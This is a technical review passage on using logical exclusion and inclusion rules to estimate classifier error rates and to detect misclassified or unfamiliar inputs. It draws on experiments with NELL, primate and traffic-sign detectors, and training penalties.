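The violation rate gives only a lower bound on the error rate. In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) tried to estimate the error rate itself by combining the rules with evidence from several classifiers that answer the same question. Their method estimates a separate error rate for each classifier on each label, not the share of inputs with at least one wrong label. They tested it on noun phrases from the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), the program that Balcan and colleagues had set out to explain.

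### How NELL used the rules

NELL started running in January 2010. It read web pages around the clock and sorted noun phrases into categories such as city, bird and company. The first version, described in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010), had 123 categories, with only 10 to 15 example phrases for each. NELL looked for text patterns and web lists in which known members of a category appeared, used them to find new members, and retrained on the enlarged category. Errors can compound in this loop, a problem usually called "semantic drift". If NELL accepts a few companies as cities, it learns patterns that fit companies, and those patterns bring in more companies.

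Exclusion rules limited what NELL added to each category. They supplied negative examples, since every known company counted as a non-city. NELL could also discard a web list that mixed companies and cities, and it did not add a phrase to a category if the phrase already belonged to a mutually exclusive one.

The rules did not stop the drift. NELL collected 242,453 beliefs in 67 days. Human judges checked 100 from each third of the run and found 90 per cent correct in the first, 71 per cent in the second and 57 per cent in the last. An exclusion rule can block a wrong addition only if NELL has already put the phrase in a category that excludes the new one. This version also never withdrew a belief, so if it wrongly accepted a phrase as a city, an exclusion rule could then keep that phrase out of its correct category.

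Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues (2018) report in *Never-Ending Learning* that many of NELL's wrong entries under "machine learning author" were computer scientists from other fields. NELL had no categories for those fields that could exclude them, so the errors broke none of its rules.

Later versions of NELL treated the rules as soft, penalizing violations rather than forbidding them. One reason to prefer soft rules is that NELL labels phrases, and a phrase can name several things. For example, "apple" can refer to a food or a company, even though no object is both.

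### From logical rules to error rates

For one phrase and one label, let *a* be a classifier's answer, from 0 (no) to 1 (yes). Let *t* be the unknown truth and *e* the classifier's unknown error rate on that label. For a given phrase, *t* is the same for all the label's classifiers. Each classifier's *e* is the same across all phrases, so evidence from one phrase can affect the estimates for others.

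Platanios and colleagues connect these quantities with logical rules. They use *probabilistic soft logic*, which turns each rule into a penalty for breaking it. The penalties take the Łukasiewicz form described earlier for violation scores, with negative values set to zero.

| Rule | Meaning | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, no error | a classifier that is not making an error matches the truth | gap between *a* and *t*, minus *e* |
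| Ensemble, error | a classifier that is making an error gives the opposite of the truth | *e* − (*a* + *t*), and *e* − (2 − *a* − *t*) |
| Exclusion | if a classifier answers "city" and the phrase is an animal, the classifier is making an error | *a*(city) + *t*(animal) − 1 − *e*(city) |
| Inclusion | if a classifier denies "animal" and the phrase is a cat, the classifier is making an error | *t*(cat) − *a*(animal) − *e*(animal) |
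| Prior belief | classifiers are usually right | gap between *a* and *t* |

The method writes out these rules for every phrase and every classifier that gave an answer. It then searches for the values of *t* and *e* that minimize the weighted sum of the penalties. This gives an estimated error rate for each classifier and a combined answer for each phrase.

The search is manageable because each penalty is a linear expression cut off at zero, or the square of such an expression. A sum of these penalties is *convex*, so it has no local minimum worse than the global one. The better-known Markov logic networks treat each statement as either true or false, and finding their best solution can take far too long on a problem of this size.

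Seven mutually exclusive categories, six classifiers and 553,940 phrases could produce about 140 million exclusion penalties. Platanios and colleagues leave out rules that cannot affect the result and split the remaining problem into small pieces that can be solved in parallel. Their longest run took about 10 minutes on a 2013 laptop, compared with about 100 minutes for the next-best method.

### A clash between "city" and "animal"

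Suppose one city classifier gives "golden eagle" a score of 0.9, while the method's current truth estimate for "animal" is 0.8. The exclusion penalty is 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 − *e*, or 0.7 − *e*, where *e* is the city classifier's estimated error rate. Raising *e* shrinks the penalty.

But a higher *e* increases the penalty on other phrases. Suppose the classifier outputs 0 for "city" on nine other phrases, and the estimated truth is also 0 for each. A classifier that is making an error should output the opposite of the truth, so each of these matches adds a penalty of *e*. If we hold the estimated truths fixed, square the penalties and weight them equally, the total is (0.7 − *e*)² + 9*e*², which is smallest at *e* = 0.07. Without the clash, the best value would be 0, and with three such clashes in ten phrases it would be 0.21.

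If the penalties are not squared, the nine phrases outweigh the one and *e* stays at 0. The framework allows both squared and unsquared penalties. In the published NIPS reviews of *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2017), one reviewer asked which version the experiments used and how the researchers had set the weights. The main text of the published paper includes neither detail.

The exclusion rule also applies in the other direction, so the same clash can penalize an animal classifier. If that classifier outputs 0.8 and the estimated truth for "city" is 0.9, its penalty is also 0.7 − *e*. But if the other city classifiers output "no" and lower the estimated truth for "city" to 0.2, the animal classifier's penalty falls to zero. The extra classifiers can thus help show which label is wrong.

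Disagreement between classifiers can raise a classifier's estimated error rate even when no rule is broken. In an example figure, Platanios and colleagues show two classifiers that score "sparrow" at 0.26 and 0.84 for the label "bird". Their estimated error rates on that label are 57 and 9 per cent. If we put the figure's numbers into the exclusion formula, the penalties on both classifiers' "bird" answers are zero, so the gap between the two estimates must come mainly from the classifiers' disagreement.

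### Why agreement cannot tell all-right from all-wrong

If several classifiers always agree, they may all be right or all be wrong. This is the *identifiability problem*, in which two opposite explanations fit the observed answers equally well. For example, two classifiers with independent errors agree on 74 per cent of inputs if their error rates are 10 and 20 per cent (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), and also if their error rates are 90 and 80 per cent. In an earlier paper also called *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2014), Platanios, Blum and Mitchell handled this by assuming that every classifier is wrong less than half the time.

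The ensemble rules have the same symmetry. Replacing every *e* with 1 − *e* and every *t* with 1 − *t* swaps the rules for a correct classifier with those for a mistaken one and leaves the total penalty unchanged.

Exclusion and inclusion rules can, in principle, distinguish classifiers that are all right from classifiers that are all wrong. Suppose every classifier answers "no" to both "city" and "animal" for the phrase "breakfast". If all these answers were wrong, breakfast would be both a city and an animal, which the exclusion rule forbids. If the classifiers say that a beagle is an animal and not a cat, reversing both answers would make it a cat that is not an animal, which the inclusion rule forbids.

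Platanios and colleagues write their exclusion and inclusion rules so that each one concludes that a classifier is making an error. If every classifier is always wrong, that conclusion is always true and the rules can never be broken. This undermines their claim that the rules may sometimes resolve the problem.

Suppose all the classifiers for each label give identical yes-or-no answers. If we assume that every answer is wrong, so that every error rate is 1 and the truth is the reverse of each answer, the ensemble, exclusion and inclusion penalties are all zero. If we assume that every answer is right, there is a penalty each time the answers violate an exclusion or inclusion rule. These rules therefore break the symmetry between the two assumptions, but they favour the assumption that every answer is wrong.

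The model has to correct this with a prior belief that classifiers are usually right. The preprint's algorithm adds that belief for every answer, so the experiments do not test whether exclusion and inclusion rules alone can solve the identifiability problem. A rule that directly penalised *t*(city) and *t*(animal) for both being high would rule out the all-wrong explanation of "breakfast". A NIPS reviewer asked why the model did not connect the two truths this way.

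### Results on NELL's noun phrases

Platanios and colleagues tested the method with two sets of rules, using the same 553,940 noun phrases and six classifiers for both. The first, NELL-7, has seven categories that all exclude one another: bird, fish, mammal, city, country, lake and river. The second, NELL-11, adds inclusion rules and broader categories, such as animal and vertebrate. The researchers had the correct labels but used them only to score the estimates.

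The strongest competing methods were the Bayesian models in another paper called *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Dubey and Mitchell, 2016). These models assume that each classifier flips the true answer with a fixed probability. The hierarchical version also shares information between similar categories and classifiers. None of the models uses exclusion or inclusion rules, though the 2016 paper proposed adding them in future work.

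In the table, "error deviation" measures the distance between the classifiers' estimated and actual error rates, and "rank deviation" measures the distance between their estimated and actual rankings from best to worst. Lower values are better for both.

| Method | Error deviation, NELL-7 | Error deviation, NELL-11 | Rank deviation, NELL-7 | Rank deviation, NELL-11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.238 | 0.303 | 7.71 | 7.54 |
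| Agreement rates (2014) | 0.260 | 0.350 | 11.4 | 11.1 |
| Simple Bayesian model (2016) | 0.231 | 0.291 | 6.00 | 5.69 |
| Hierarchical Bayesian model (2016) | 0.229 | 0.324 | 5.03 | 5.14 |
| Logical rules (2017) | 0.152 | 0.180 | 3.71 | 4.77 |

The new method's error deviation was 34 per cent lower than the best rival's on NELL-7 and 38 per cent lower on NELL-11. Its combined answers were also better at ranking true members of a category above non-members. The area under the precision-recall curve, which measures this, was 0.508 on NELL-7 and 0.615 on NELL-11, compared with 0.452 and 0.477 for the best rivals.

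The deviation of 0.152 is larger than the abstract's "within a few percent of the true accuracy" because it is a sum over classifiers. Platanios and colleagues call it a "mean absolute deviation", but they add up the classifiers' absolute differences within each category and then average these totals over categories. The rank figures support this reading. With six classifiers, the average difference in rank cannot exceed 3, yet one method in the paper scores 12.0.

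Dividing by six gives an average estimation error of about 2.5 percentage points per classifier on NELL-7 and 3.0 on NELL-11, compared with 3.8 and 4.9 for the best competing methods. These averages would be somewhat larger if fewer than six classifiers counted for some categories, since some classifiers did not answer for every phrase.

Whether an error of 2.5 points is small depends on how often the classifiers are wrong, and the paper does not list their actual error rates. If a classifier were wrong on 3 per cent of phrases, an estimate of zero would be off by only 3 points. Error rates that low are plausible for some NELL categories, since Platanios and colleagues' 2014 paper plots its classifiers' error rates for "bird" on an axis that stops at 10 per cent.

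The rankings are easier to judge, because a random ordering of six classifiers would give an average rank deviation of about 11.7. The new method's deviations of 3.71 and 4.77 are much better, while the agreement-rate method does about as well as chance. In the 2014 experiments, the agreement-rate method had ranked four classifiers perfectly on all 15 categories, so a method that works on one set of NELL classifiers may fail on another.

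### How much the rules contributed

Platanios and colleagues did not test their method on NELL-7 or NELL-11 without the exclusion and inclusion rules. The methods they compared it with also differ from it in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the rules. The researchers say only that the rules partly explain the improvement.

The method also outperformed the other methods on data with no such rules. One test used 15 NELL categories, with four classifiers and about 20,000 phrases per category. Another used brain scans of people reading a novel, and the classifiers had to pick which of two passages matched a scan. The new method's error deviation was 12 per cent lower than the next-best method's on the NELL data and 5 per cent lower on the brain data. On smaller versions of the two datasets, it was 20 and 25 per cent lower, respectively.

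The larger gaps of 34 and 38 per cent on the data with rules suggest that the rules helped, but the datasets also differ in their classifiers, categories and number of phrases. A NIPS reviewer asked whether the method gained from using the classifiers' probabilities, which earlier methods had rounded to yes or no, and still considered the question open after the researchers replied. A run without the rules would have separated these explanations.

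### Applying the method to neural networks

The paper does not name the six classifiers in its experiments, but refers to a description of NELL. Mitchell and colleagues list NELL's methods for classifying phrases, each of which uses a different kind of evidence, such as spelling, surrounding words, images or the layout of web pages. NELL's designers chose this variety because classifiers that use different evidence are less likely to make the same mistakes. One of the methods learns its representations of phrases with a neural architecture, but the experiments did not test a deep network with one output per label.

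Even so, their mistakes were far from independent. For the four NELL classifiers in the 2014 paper, the researchers compared how often both classifiers in a pair were wrong with the rate expected if their errors were independent. Their measure of dependence would be 0 for independent errors, but it was 8.2, so joint errors were on average roughly nine times as common as independence would predict. Networks that share features or training data could be even more dependent.

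A single multi-label network would give the method much less evidence, because with one answer per label there is no disagreement between classifiers. If the network's yes-or-no answers break no rule, the method can accept them all as true and set every error rate to zero, making the total penalty zero. Errors that break no rule would then have no effect on the estimate. Training several networks would restore some disagreement, but only where their errors differ. Platanios and colleagues point out that copies of one classifier always agree, so their agreement gives no information about whether they are right.

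Later work on neural networks has connected violations with accuracy in other ways. Li and colleagues treat each labelled example as a rule that the input must receive its correct label, so every wrong prediction is a violation. If these are the only rules, the violation rate equals the error rate. But writing the rules requires the correct labels, so this does not estimate accuracy on unlabelled data. The bounds of Gorbett and colleagues need no labels, but they concern errors that two models share, not the accuracy of either one.

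## Experiments on unfamiliar and misclassified images

Kirchheim and colleagues tested the check directly on deep networks, using it to detect out-of-distribution inputs, such as a photograph of a teapot shown to networks trained only on primates. They expected the networks' predictions for such a photograph to contradict one another, so their system rejects every image whose predictions break a rule. It also rejects some *familiar* images, meaning new images of the same kinds as the training data. Almost half of the familiar primate images it rejected had the wrong species label.

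### How the system scores an image

A separate network, called a concept detector, answers each question about the image, such as which species it shows or whether the animal is an ape. A logic program then checks whether the answers form a legal labelling.

The simplest version, the *rule check alone*, gives an image an outlier score of 1 if the detectors' answers break a rule and 0 if they don't. It therefore accepts an unfamiliar image whenever the answers break no rule. For this reason, Kirchheim and colleagues also built a *combined method*, which gives every violation the highest score and ranks the remaining images by the detectors' confidence, with lower confidence giving a higher score. A detector's confidence is the probability it assigns to its top answer. For comparison, *confidence alone* scores images by the same detectors' confidence and ignores the rules.

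Another version adds a detector that classifies whether an image shows a primate, and a rule that the image must show one. Unlike the others, this version needs unfamiliar images for training. Kirchheim and colleagues trained each system ten times from different random starting points and averaged the results.

### Results on primates

The primate experiment tests the rules in this article most directly because it uses only inclusion and exclusion rules between classes. Its dataset, PrimateNet, has 16 classes from ImageNet, each with 1,300 training images and 50 test images. The experiment uses the system described earlier, which has one detector for the 16 classes, seven for broader groups, and only 16 legal outputs out of 2,048. Under the rules, which come from WordNet, every gibbon is a lesser ape, every lesser ape is an ape, and groups at the same level exclude each other.

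The unfamiliar images came from seven collections, including close-ups of textures and images designed to fool networks. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) found that in some popular test sets of unfamiliar images for ImageNet, more than half of the supposedly unfamiliar images showed objects from familiar classes. They built a replacement called NINCO, which is one of the seven collections used here, and checked every image in it. The problem is probably smaller for PrimateNet, since an image only has to fall outside 16 classes rather than 1,000.

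Kirchheim and colleagues measured performance mainly by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher outlier score than a randomly chosen familiar one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 50 per cent and perfect separation gives 100. The table also includes their results on traffic signs and fruit.

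| Method | Primates | Traffic signs | Fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule check alone | 73.90 | 86.08 | 74.55 |
| Confidence alone | 95.89 | 99.77 | 98.19 |
| Combined method | 92.19 | 99.85 | 98.51 |
| Combined method, with examples of unfamiliar images | 94.35 | 99.94 | 99.91 |
| Best other method | 99.59 | 99.70 | 99.94 |

On primates, the rule check alone did much better than guessing but worse than every other method. Adding the rules to the confidence score made the score perform worse, with or without the extra primate detector. The best other method, which detects unusual activity inside a single network, separated the two kinds of image almost perfectly.

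A yes-or-no check is at a disadvantage on this measure because it produces only two scores. Familiar and unfamiliar images that pass all get the same score, and each tied pair counts as half correct. A graded score could still order most of those pairs correctly.

For a yes-or-no check, the AUROC equals 50 plus half the difference between the violation rates for unfamiliar and familiar images. An AUROC of 73.90 means the violation rate was 47.8 percentage points higher on unfamiliar images. The same calculation gives differences of 72.2 points for traffic signs and 49.1 for fruit.

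The rule check has a lower AUROC than the confidence score partly because it gives only a yes or a no, but mainly because many unfamiliar images break no rule. Confidence alone can catch 95 per cent of unfamiliar images while rejecting 14.1 per cent of familiar ones. Even when confidence is reduced to a yes or a no at that threshold, its AUROC is 90.4.

### Rejected images of familiar species

The species detector misclassified 46.8 per cent of the familiar images that the rule check rejected, compared with 18.6 per cent of all familiar images. A rejected familiar image was therefore about two and a half times as likely to be misclassified as the average familiar image.

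In a test of out-of-distribution detection, a method should accept every familiar image and reject every unfamiliar one. Rejecting a photograph of a familiar animal, such as a gibbon, is therefore a false alarm even if the network called it a baboon. Kirchheim and colleagues conclude that the rules worked as intended but that rejecting misclassified familiar images lowered the scores.

The same rejection is a success for someone who wants to find errors. In the other 53.2 per cent of rejections, the species is right but the answers still break a rule, so at least one group answer must be wrong. For example, the system may correctly label an animal as a gibbon but also label it as not an ape. A user who needs only the species would find these rejections unnecessary, because the wrong group answer matters only to someone who uses it.

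The paper does not give the share of familiar images that the check rejected, which is needed to work out what share of the species errors it caught. If the check rejected a share *r* of familiar images, it caught 0.468*r* / 0.186 of the species errors. For example, if it rejected 10 per cent of familiar images, it would have caught about 25 per cent of the errors.

The AUROCs in the table limit *r*. Moving an unfamiliar image to the highest score can only raise the AUROC, so the drop from 95.89 to 92.19 must come from familiar images that broke a rule. Each of these images can lower the AUROC by only a limited amount, so a drop of 3.7 points requires *r* to be at least 5 per cent. If *r* were above about 11 per cent, the combined method would score below 92.19 even if it ranked all the other images perfectly. These limits assume that the combined method and confidence alone weight the detectors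 equally.

The check therefore caught between 13 and 28 per cent of the species errors. A violation was strong evidence of a problem, but the network still predicted the wrong species for 15 to 17 per cent of the familiar images that passed, only slightly below the overall error rate of 18.6 per cent.

The same limits put the violation rate on unfamiliar images at 53 to 59 per cent. But the species detector must choose one of 16 primates, so it is wrong about any image that shows none of them. For nearly all of the 41 to 47 per cent that passed, the outputs were therefore consistent with each other but included the wrong species. If the detectors had answered at random, with every output equally likely, fewer than 1 per cent would have passed. The outputs were largely correlated, even though each came from a separate network.

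### Why more detectors mean more false alarms

Kirchheim and colleagues prove that adding a detector never makes it more likely that all the answers about an image are correct. For example, if each detector is right on 99 per cent of familiar images and their errors are independent, eight detectors are all correct on only 92.3 per cent of those images.

On PrimateNet, nearly all of these extra mistakes would lead to rejections. Each species allows only one combination of group answers, so any wrong group answer breaks a rule when the species is right. With seven group detectors that each have an error rate of 1 per cent, the system would reject 6.8 per cent of familiar images even if it always identified the species correctly.

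Adding rules has a similar effect, since a new rule can make a legal combination illegal but never the reverse. Kirchheim and colleagues argue that a growing system therefore becomes "increasingly unusable but not increasingly unsafe". It tends towards rejecting everything, because extra detectors and rules never turn a rejection by the rule check into an acceptance.

This argument leaves out the harm a rejection can do. In a wildlife survey, discarding every rejected image would also remove many correctly identified animals. A person could review the rejected images instead, but each additional detector would add to that person's work.

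More detectors also create more chances for a contradiction when the input is unfamiliar. An extra detector helps if it exposes enough unfamiliar or misclassified images to outweigh the familiar images it gets wrong.

### Traffic signs and fruit

The combined method did better on traffic signs and fruit, where the rules connect each class to its colour or shape. For example, a stop sign has to be a red octagon. Such a rule has the same form as an inclusion rule, but it connects a class to a visible property rather than to a broader class.

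The traffic-sign dataset has 43 types of sign. Three detectors identify each sign, one by type, one by colour and one by shape, and only 43 of the 1,720 possible combinations are legal. Kirchheim and colleagues didn't have to label colour or shape by hand, because traffic regulations fix both for each type. The fruit experiment uses two detectors, one for 33 types of fruit and one for colour, with rules such as "a banana is yellow".

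On traffic signs, adding the rules raised the AUROC from 99.77 to 99.85. The gain is small but statistically significant, and there was little room for improvement. At the threshold that catches 95 per cent of unfamiliar images, the share of familiar signs rejected fell from 0.99 to 0.60 per cent. On fruit, the AUROC rose from 98.19 to 98.51, but the standard errors of about 0.3 make this gain uncertain.

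The rules helped here because familiar images rarely broke them, so giving violations a high score did little harm. By the same reasoning as for the primates, the rule check rejected at most about 0.2 per cent of familiar traffic signs and 2 per cent of familiar fruit, compared with 5 to 11 per cent of primates.

The experiments don't show how much of this difference comes from the kind of rule. The traffic-sign and fruit systems also had fewer detectors, and telling red from blue is easier than telling similar monkeys apart. The unfamiliar images in the traffic-sign test were mostly scenes, everyday objects and textures, which look little like signs.

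Even so, about 28 per cent of the unfamiliar images in that test produced a legal combination of type, colour and shape, compared with 2.5 per cent expected from random answers. The type detector classified one such image as a "keep left" sign with 96 per cent confidence, and the other detectors detected a blue circle, as the rules require. The extra detector, meant to recognise whether an image shows a traffic sign, was also wrong. Kirchheim and colleagues note that the image resembles a round blue sign. An image that looks enough like a sign to mislead one detector may also mislead the others into giving matching answers.

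### Better networks and shared networks

In their follow-up, Kirchheim and Ortmeier repeated the traffic-sign experiment and again got an AUROC of about 86 for the rule check alone. They also tried other network designs with a weighted version of the rule check, which performed almost identically to the unweighted one on this dataset. The weighted version's AUROC ranged from 81.9 with a small standard network (ResNet-18) to 90.3 with a vision transformer, a more powerful design. With only a few of the 43 rules, the method barely beat guessing, but it improved steadily as they added the rest.

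Kirchheim and Ortmeier then replaced the separate networks with one shared network that had a small output layer for each question. The AUROC of the rule check alone fell from 86.2 to 47.7, which means violations were slightly less common on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. They had predicted that correlated errors would cause a drop.

Correlated errors cannot be the whole explanation, because they would mainly reduce violations, and violations became far more common on familiar images. Adding the rules to the confidence score cut its AUROC from 99.1 to 57.0, which is possible only if the check rejected between 57 and 59 per cent of the familiar signs. With separate networks, it rejected at most about 0.2 per cent. Assuming that the labels and rules were correct, at least one output was wrong on each rejected sign.

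On unfamiliar images, the violation rate fell from about 72 to about 54 per cent, which fits the prediction about correlated errors. But the experiment mostly shows that the check fails when some outputs are inaccurate on ordinary inputs. It does not show how the check would perform on a shared network whose outputs are all accurate, which is more common in practice.

Kirchheim and Ortmeier also tested the strict rule check on photographs of faces, where its AUROC was 51.1, about the same as guessing. A search algorithm had chosen the rules because they helped a weighted method tell familiar faces from unfamiliar images. Under one rule, every person is young, and under another, anyone wearing lipstick has grey hair. Ordinary faces often break such rules, so the result is weak evidence of how the check performs with rules that are true.

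### Other kinds of distribution shift

The unfamiliar images in these experiments mostly show unfamiliar kinds of object, but images can also show familiar objects in new conditions. In *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models*, Leiva, Ngu and colleagues (2025) studied this case with simulated aerial images of a city. They trained six models to find and classify objects, one in clear conditions and each of the other five in one kind of weather, such as fog or snow. They then tested the models on 15 sets of images with mixed weather.

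The only rule was that an object cannot belong to more than one of the four classes (pedestrians, vehicles, nature and construction). The system violated this rule when it accepted different classes for the same object from different models. Leiva and colleagues' method selects which models to trust for which classes, keeping as many predictions as possible while limiting the number of violations. *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (2026), which uses the same approach, notes that the rule holds unchanged in any new environment.

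On average, the method's accuracy was 16.6 per cent higher, in relative terms, than the best single model's. In one of the hardest test sets, which mixed all the weather conditions, accuracy rose only from 10 to 11 per cent. The exclusion rule may not account for all of the improvement, because the method also discards predictions that a separate set of learned rules identifies as likely errors. The main results show that performance tends to fall as the weather gets worse, but they don't include the rate of conflicts at each level of severity. They therefore show that conflicts can be useful under distribution shift, but not that conflicts become more common.

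Violations may rise less when an unfamiliar object belongs to a familiar group. In *ProHOC*, Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand (2025) trained a separate network for each level of a class hierarchy and tested them on classes missing from the training data. They found that the networks for broad categories were better at placing these objects in the correct group. For example, a network may still recognise an unfamiliar breed of cat as a cat. If the breed network then chooses a known breed of cat, its prediction is wrong but consistent with the label "cat".

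Wallin and colleagues combine the probabilities from all the levels and allow the answer "a cat, but none of the known breeds", rather than rejecting images whose answers conflict. This answer becomes more likely when the broad network is confident and the breed network is unsure. Rejecting the image would discard the correct information that the animal is a cat.

The largest reported rise in violations comes from Sudoku, which forbids repeating a digit in any row, column or box. Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, compare results for puzzles with different numbers of starting digits. A neural solver called SATNet solved 98.3 per cent of puzzles with 31 to 42 starting digits, the range it was trained on, but 3.2 per cent of puzzles with 17 to 34. The best purely neural solver in their comparison, AKOrN, failed on about 10.5 per cent of the puzzles with fewer digits, even with 4,096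 attempts at each.

Kong and colleagues cite these figures from other researchers' experiments to argue that neural solvers need a separate program to check their answers. Puzzles with fewer starting digits are also usually harder, so the drop doesn't measure unfamiliarity alone.

Sudoku also differs from image classification in that a standard puzzle has exactly one solution, which makes the check look much more powerful. If a completed grid keeps the starting digits and is wrong, it must break a rule, so the violation rate equals the error rate. Class hierarchies allow many legal labellings for the same photograph, and the primate detectors produced one of them for more than 40 per cent of the unfamiliar images.

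## Networks trained or built to obey the rules

The primate and traffic-sign detectors learned from labels alone, and the rules were used only afterwards to check their predictions. A developer can also use the rules earlier, by penalizing violations during training or by designing a network whose outputs cannot break a rule. Both approaches reduce violations, but they may not reduce errors by as much. Suppose a network has an error rate of 20 per cent and a violation rate of 10 per cent, so the check catches half the errors. If training on the rules lowers these rates to 18 and 2 per cent, the network has improved slightly, but the check now catches only one error in nine.

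### Violations after ordinary training

A network trained on labels that obey the rules can still break them. In *LogicNet*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2023) trained networks to assign 22 labels for facial hair and baldness, using 37,565 photographs with consistent labels. They then ran the networks on 603,910 unlabelled photographs. Some of their rules forbid combinations, such as "clean-shaven" with "short beard". Others require at least one "yes" in a group of options that together cover every face. A network breaks the second kind of rule when it answers "no" to every option in the group, which a check that uses only exclusion and inclusion rules would miss.

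The table compares four ways of training the same kind of network. "Average accuracy" is the mean of the accuracy on labels that should be "yes" and the accuracy on labels that should be "no", measured on separate, labelled photographs.

| Training method | Faces with only gaps | Faces with a contradiction | Violation rate | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.9% | 1.0% | 40.9% | 79.2% |
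| Penalty for broken rules | 50.9% | 0.05% | 51.0% | 79.6% |
| Weights that balance "yes" and "no" | 5.2% | 51.8% | 57.1% | 86.2% |
| LogicNet | 23.0% | 2.4% | 25.5% | 83.7% |

Wu and colleagues' LogicNet adds a second network that estimates whether a set of labels is consistent. The second network learns from the classifier's predictions and from training labels that the researchers deliberately corrupted. The classifier then learns both to match the correct labels and to get a high consistency estimate. This cut the violation rate by more than a third, but the predictions for a quarter of the faces still broke a rule.

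The network with the highest average accuracy also had the highest violation rate, so choosing the network with the fewest violations would have ruled it out. Counting only contradictions is no better a guide to accuracy, because they were more common with LogicNet than after ordinary training, although LogicNet was more accurate.

Gaps and contradictions tend to trade off, because a network that predicts "yes" more often leaves fewer groups empty but has more chances to produce contradictions. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly larger training set, a method that concentrates on hard examples produced a network that predicted "no" too often. It left a gap on 97 per cent of the faces but produced no contradictions, so a check limited to exclusion and inclusion rules would have detected no problem.

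### Adding a penalty to the training loss

The simplest way to teach a network the rules is to add the violation score to the quantity that training minimizes:

total loss = error on the known labels + λ · average violation score

The number λ sets how much the rules count. The penalty also applies to unlabelled training images, where it helps most. If every image has a full set of labels, the labels already contain the information in the rules.

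Melacci and colleagues tested this on three sets of images, with labels for only 30 per cent of the training images:

- ANIMALS has seven main classes, such as albatross and zebra, and 26 auxiliary classes for broader groups and features, such as "bird" and "black stripes".
- CIFAR-100 has 100 main classes and 20 superclasses.
- PASCAL-Part has 20 kinds of object and 44 kinds of part, such as "handlebar". Its rules list the parts an object can have and the objects a part can belong to.

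They started from a network already trained on ImageNet and either retrained only its last layer or fine-tuned it, which means also adjusting the layers just before the last. The table shows the fine-tuned networks' results on test images, without and with the penalty. The main-class figure is accuracy for the first two sets. For PASCAL-Part, where an image can show several objects, it is the F1 score, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of true labels found.

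| Image set | Violation score, without → with | F1 over all classes, without → with | Main classes, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANIMALS | 0.38 → 0.09 | 98.6 → 99.2 | 98.5 → 99.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.96 → 0.44 | 59.3 → 64.0 | 60.5 → 61.6 |
| PASCAL-Part | 2.45 → 0.84 | 69.1 → 71.0 | 70.4 → 75.0 |

The penalty improved every measure, but it reduced violations far more than errors. On CIFAR-100, the violation score fell by 54 per cent, while the share of images with the wrong main class fell only from 39.5 to 38.4 per cent. Most mistakes about the main class therefore remained, and the weaker conflicts between labels made them harder to detect by checking the rules.

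A stronger penalty can make a network more consistent but less accurate. For the PASCAL-Part networks with only the last layer retrained, increasing λ from 0.1 to 1 lowered the violation score from 1.74 to 0.74. It also lowered the F1 score for objects from 75.9 to 69.5, below the 73.8 of the network trained without a penalty. Wang and colleagues' theorem allows for this outcome.

### Rejecting images after training on the rules

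Melacci and colleagues then used the violation score as a check, rejecting any image whose score exceeded a threshold. Their main test used deliberately altered images, but they also report accuracy on ordinary test images, counting every rejection as an error. The drop in accuracy is therefore the share of these ordinary images that the network classified correctly but the check rejected.

These figures give a rough idea of how well the check finds ordinary mistakes on CIFAR-100. The threshold was meant to reject about 10 per cent of ordinary images, and the last column assumes that each network rejected exactly 10 per cent of the test images.

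| CIFAR-100 network | Penalty | Images misclassified | Correct images rejected | Misclassified share of rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | none | 49.0% | 2.9% | 71% |
| Last layer only | moderate | 47.1% | 3.5% | 65% |
| Last layer only | strong | 49.5% | 4.4% | 56% |
| Fine-tuned | none | 40.6% | 2.0% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned | moderate | 40.0% | 3.3% | 67% |

By this estimate, rejected images were misclassified more often than average for every network, but the gap shrank as the penalty grew. With the strong penalty, the check did only slightly better than rejecting images at random. The trend depends on differences of one or two percentage points and on equal rejection rates, so it is suggestive at best.

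The networks rarely made mistakes on ANIMALS, so the check had fewer to find. The fine-tuned network without the penalty misclassified 1.4 per cent of ordinary images, while the check rejected 5.9 per cent that the network had classified correctly. At least four in five rejected images had therefore been given the right main class, though some of the auxiliary answers may have been wrong.

The altered images gave the opposite result. Melacci and colleagues changed test images slightly to mislead the networks, without trying to satisfy the rules that link main and auxiliary classes. They counted an altered image as a success if the network classified it correctly or the check rejected it. Dividing the extra successes from the check by the failures without it gives the share of failures that the check caught.

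| Network | ANIMALS, no penalty | ANIMALS, penalty | CIFAR-100, no penalty | CIFAR-100, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 74% | 83% | 6% | 12% |
| Fine-tuned | 77% | 93% | 13% | 18% |

Here the penalty made the check more effective, probably because training lowers the violation score on ordinary images, and with it the threshold, which makes altered images easier to detect. Ordinary mistakes become harder to detect because they occur on the kind of image whose violation score the penalty has lowered.

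These tests provide little evidence about natural changes such as fog or a new camera, because the researchers chose the alterations to cause errors. Someone who knows the rules can also cause errors that pass the check.

### Paired outputs and the choice of rules

That explanation fails if the outputs are strongly paired. Melacci and colleagues define pairing by comparing the average violation score on the training data with the average on points scattered just outside the region where those data lie. If the two averages are nearly equal, whether both are low or both are high, the outputs are strongly paired and the score cannot separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

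The rules for CIFAR-100 are parent-child relations, such as "every beaver is an aquatic mammal", and an exclusion rule among the 100 main classes. A network can obey all of them and still be wrong, for example if it mistakes a beaver for a trout and also changes the superclass from "aquatic mammals" to "fish". When Melacci and colleagues inspected the altered images that misled their networks, they often found that a wrong class and its matching superclass were both strongly predicted.

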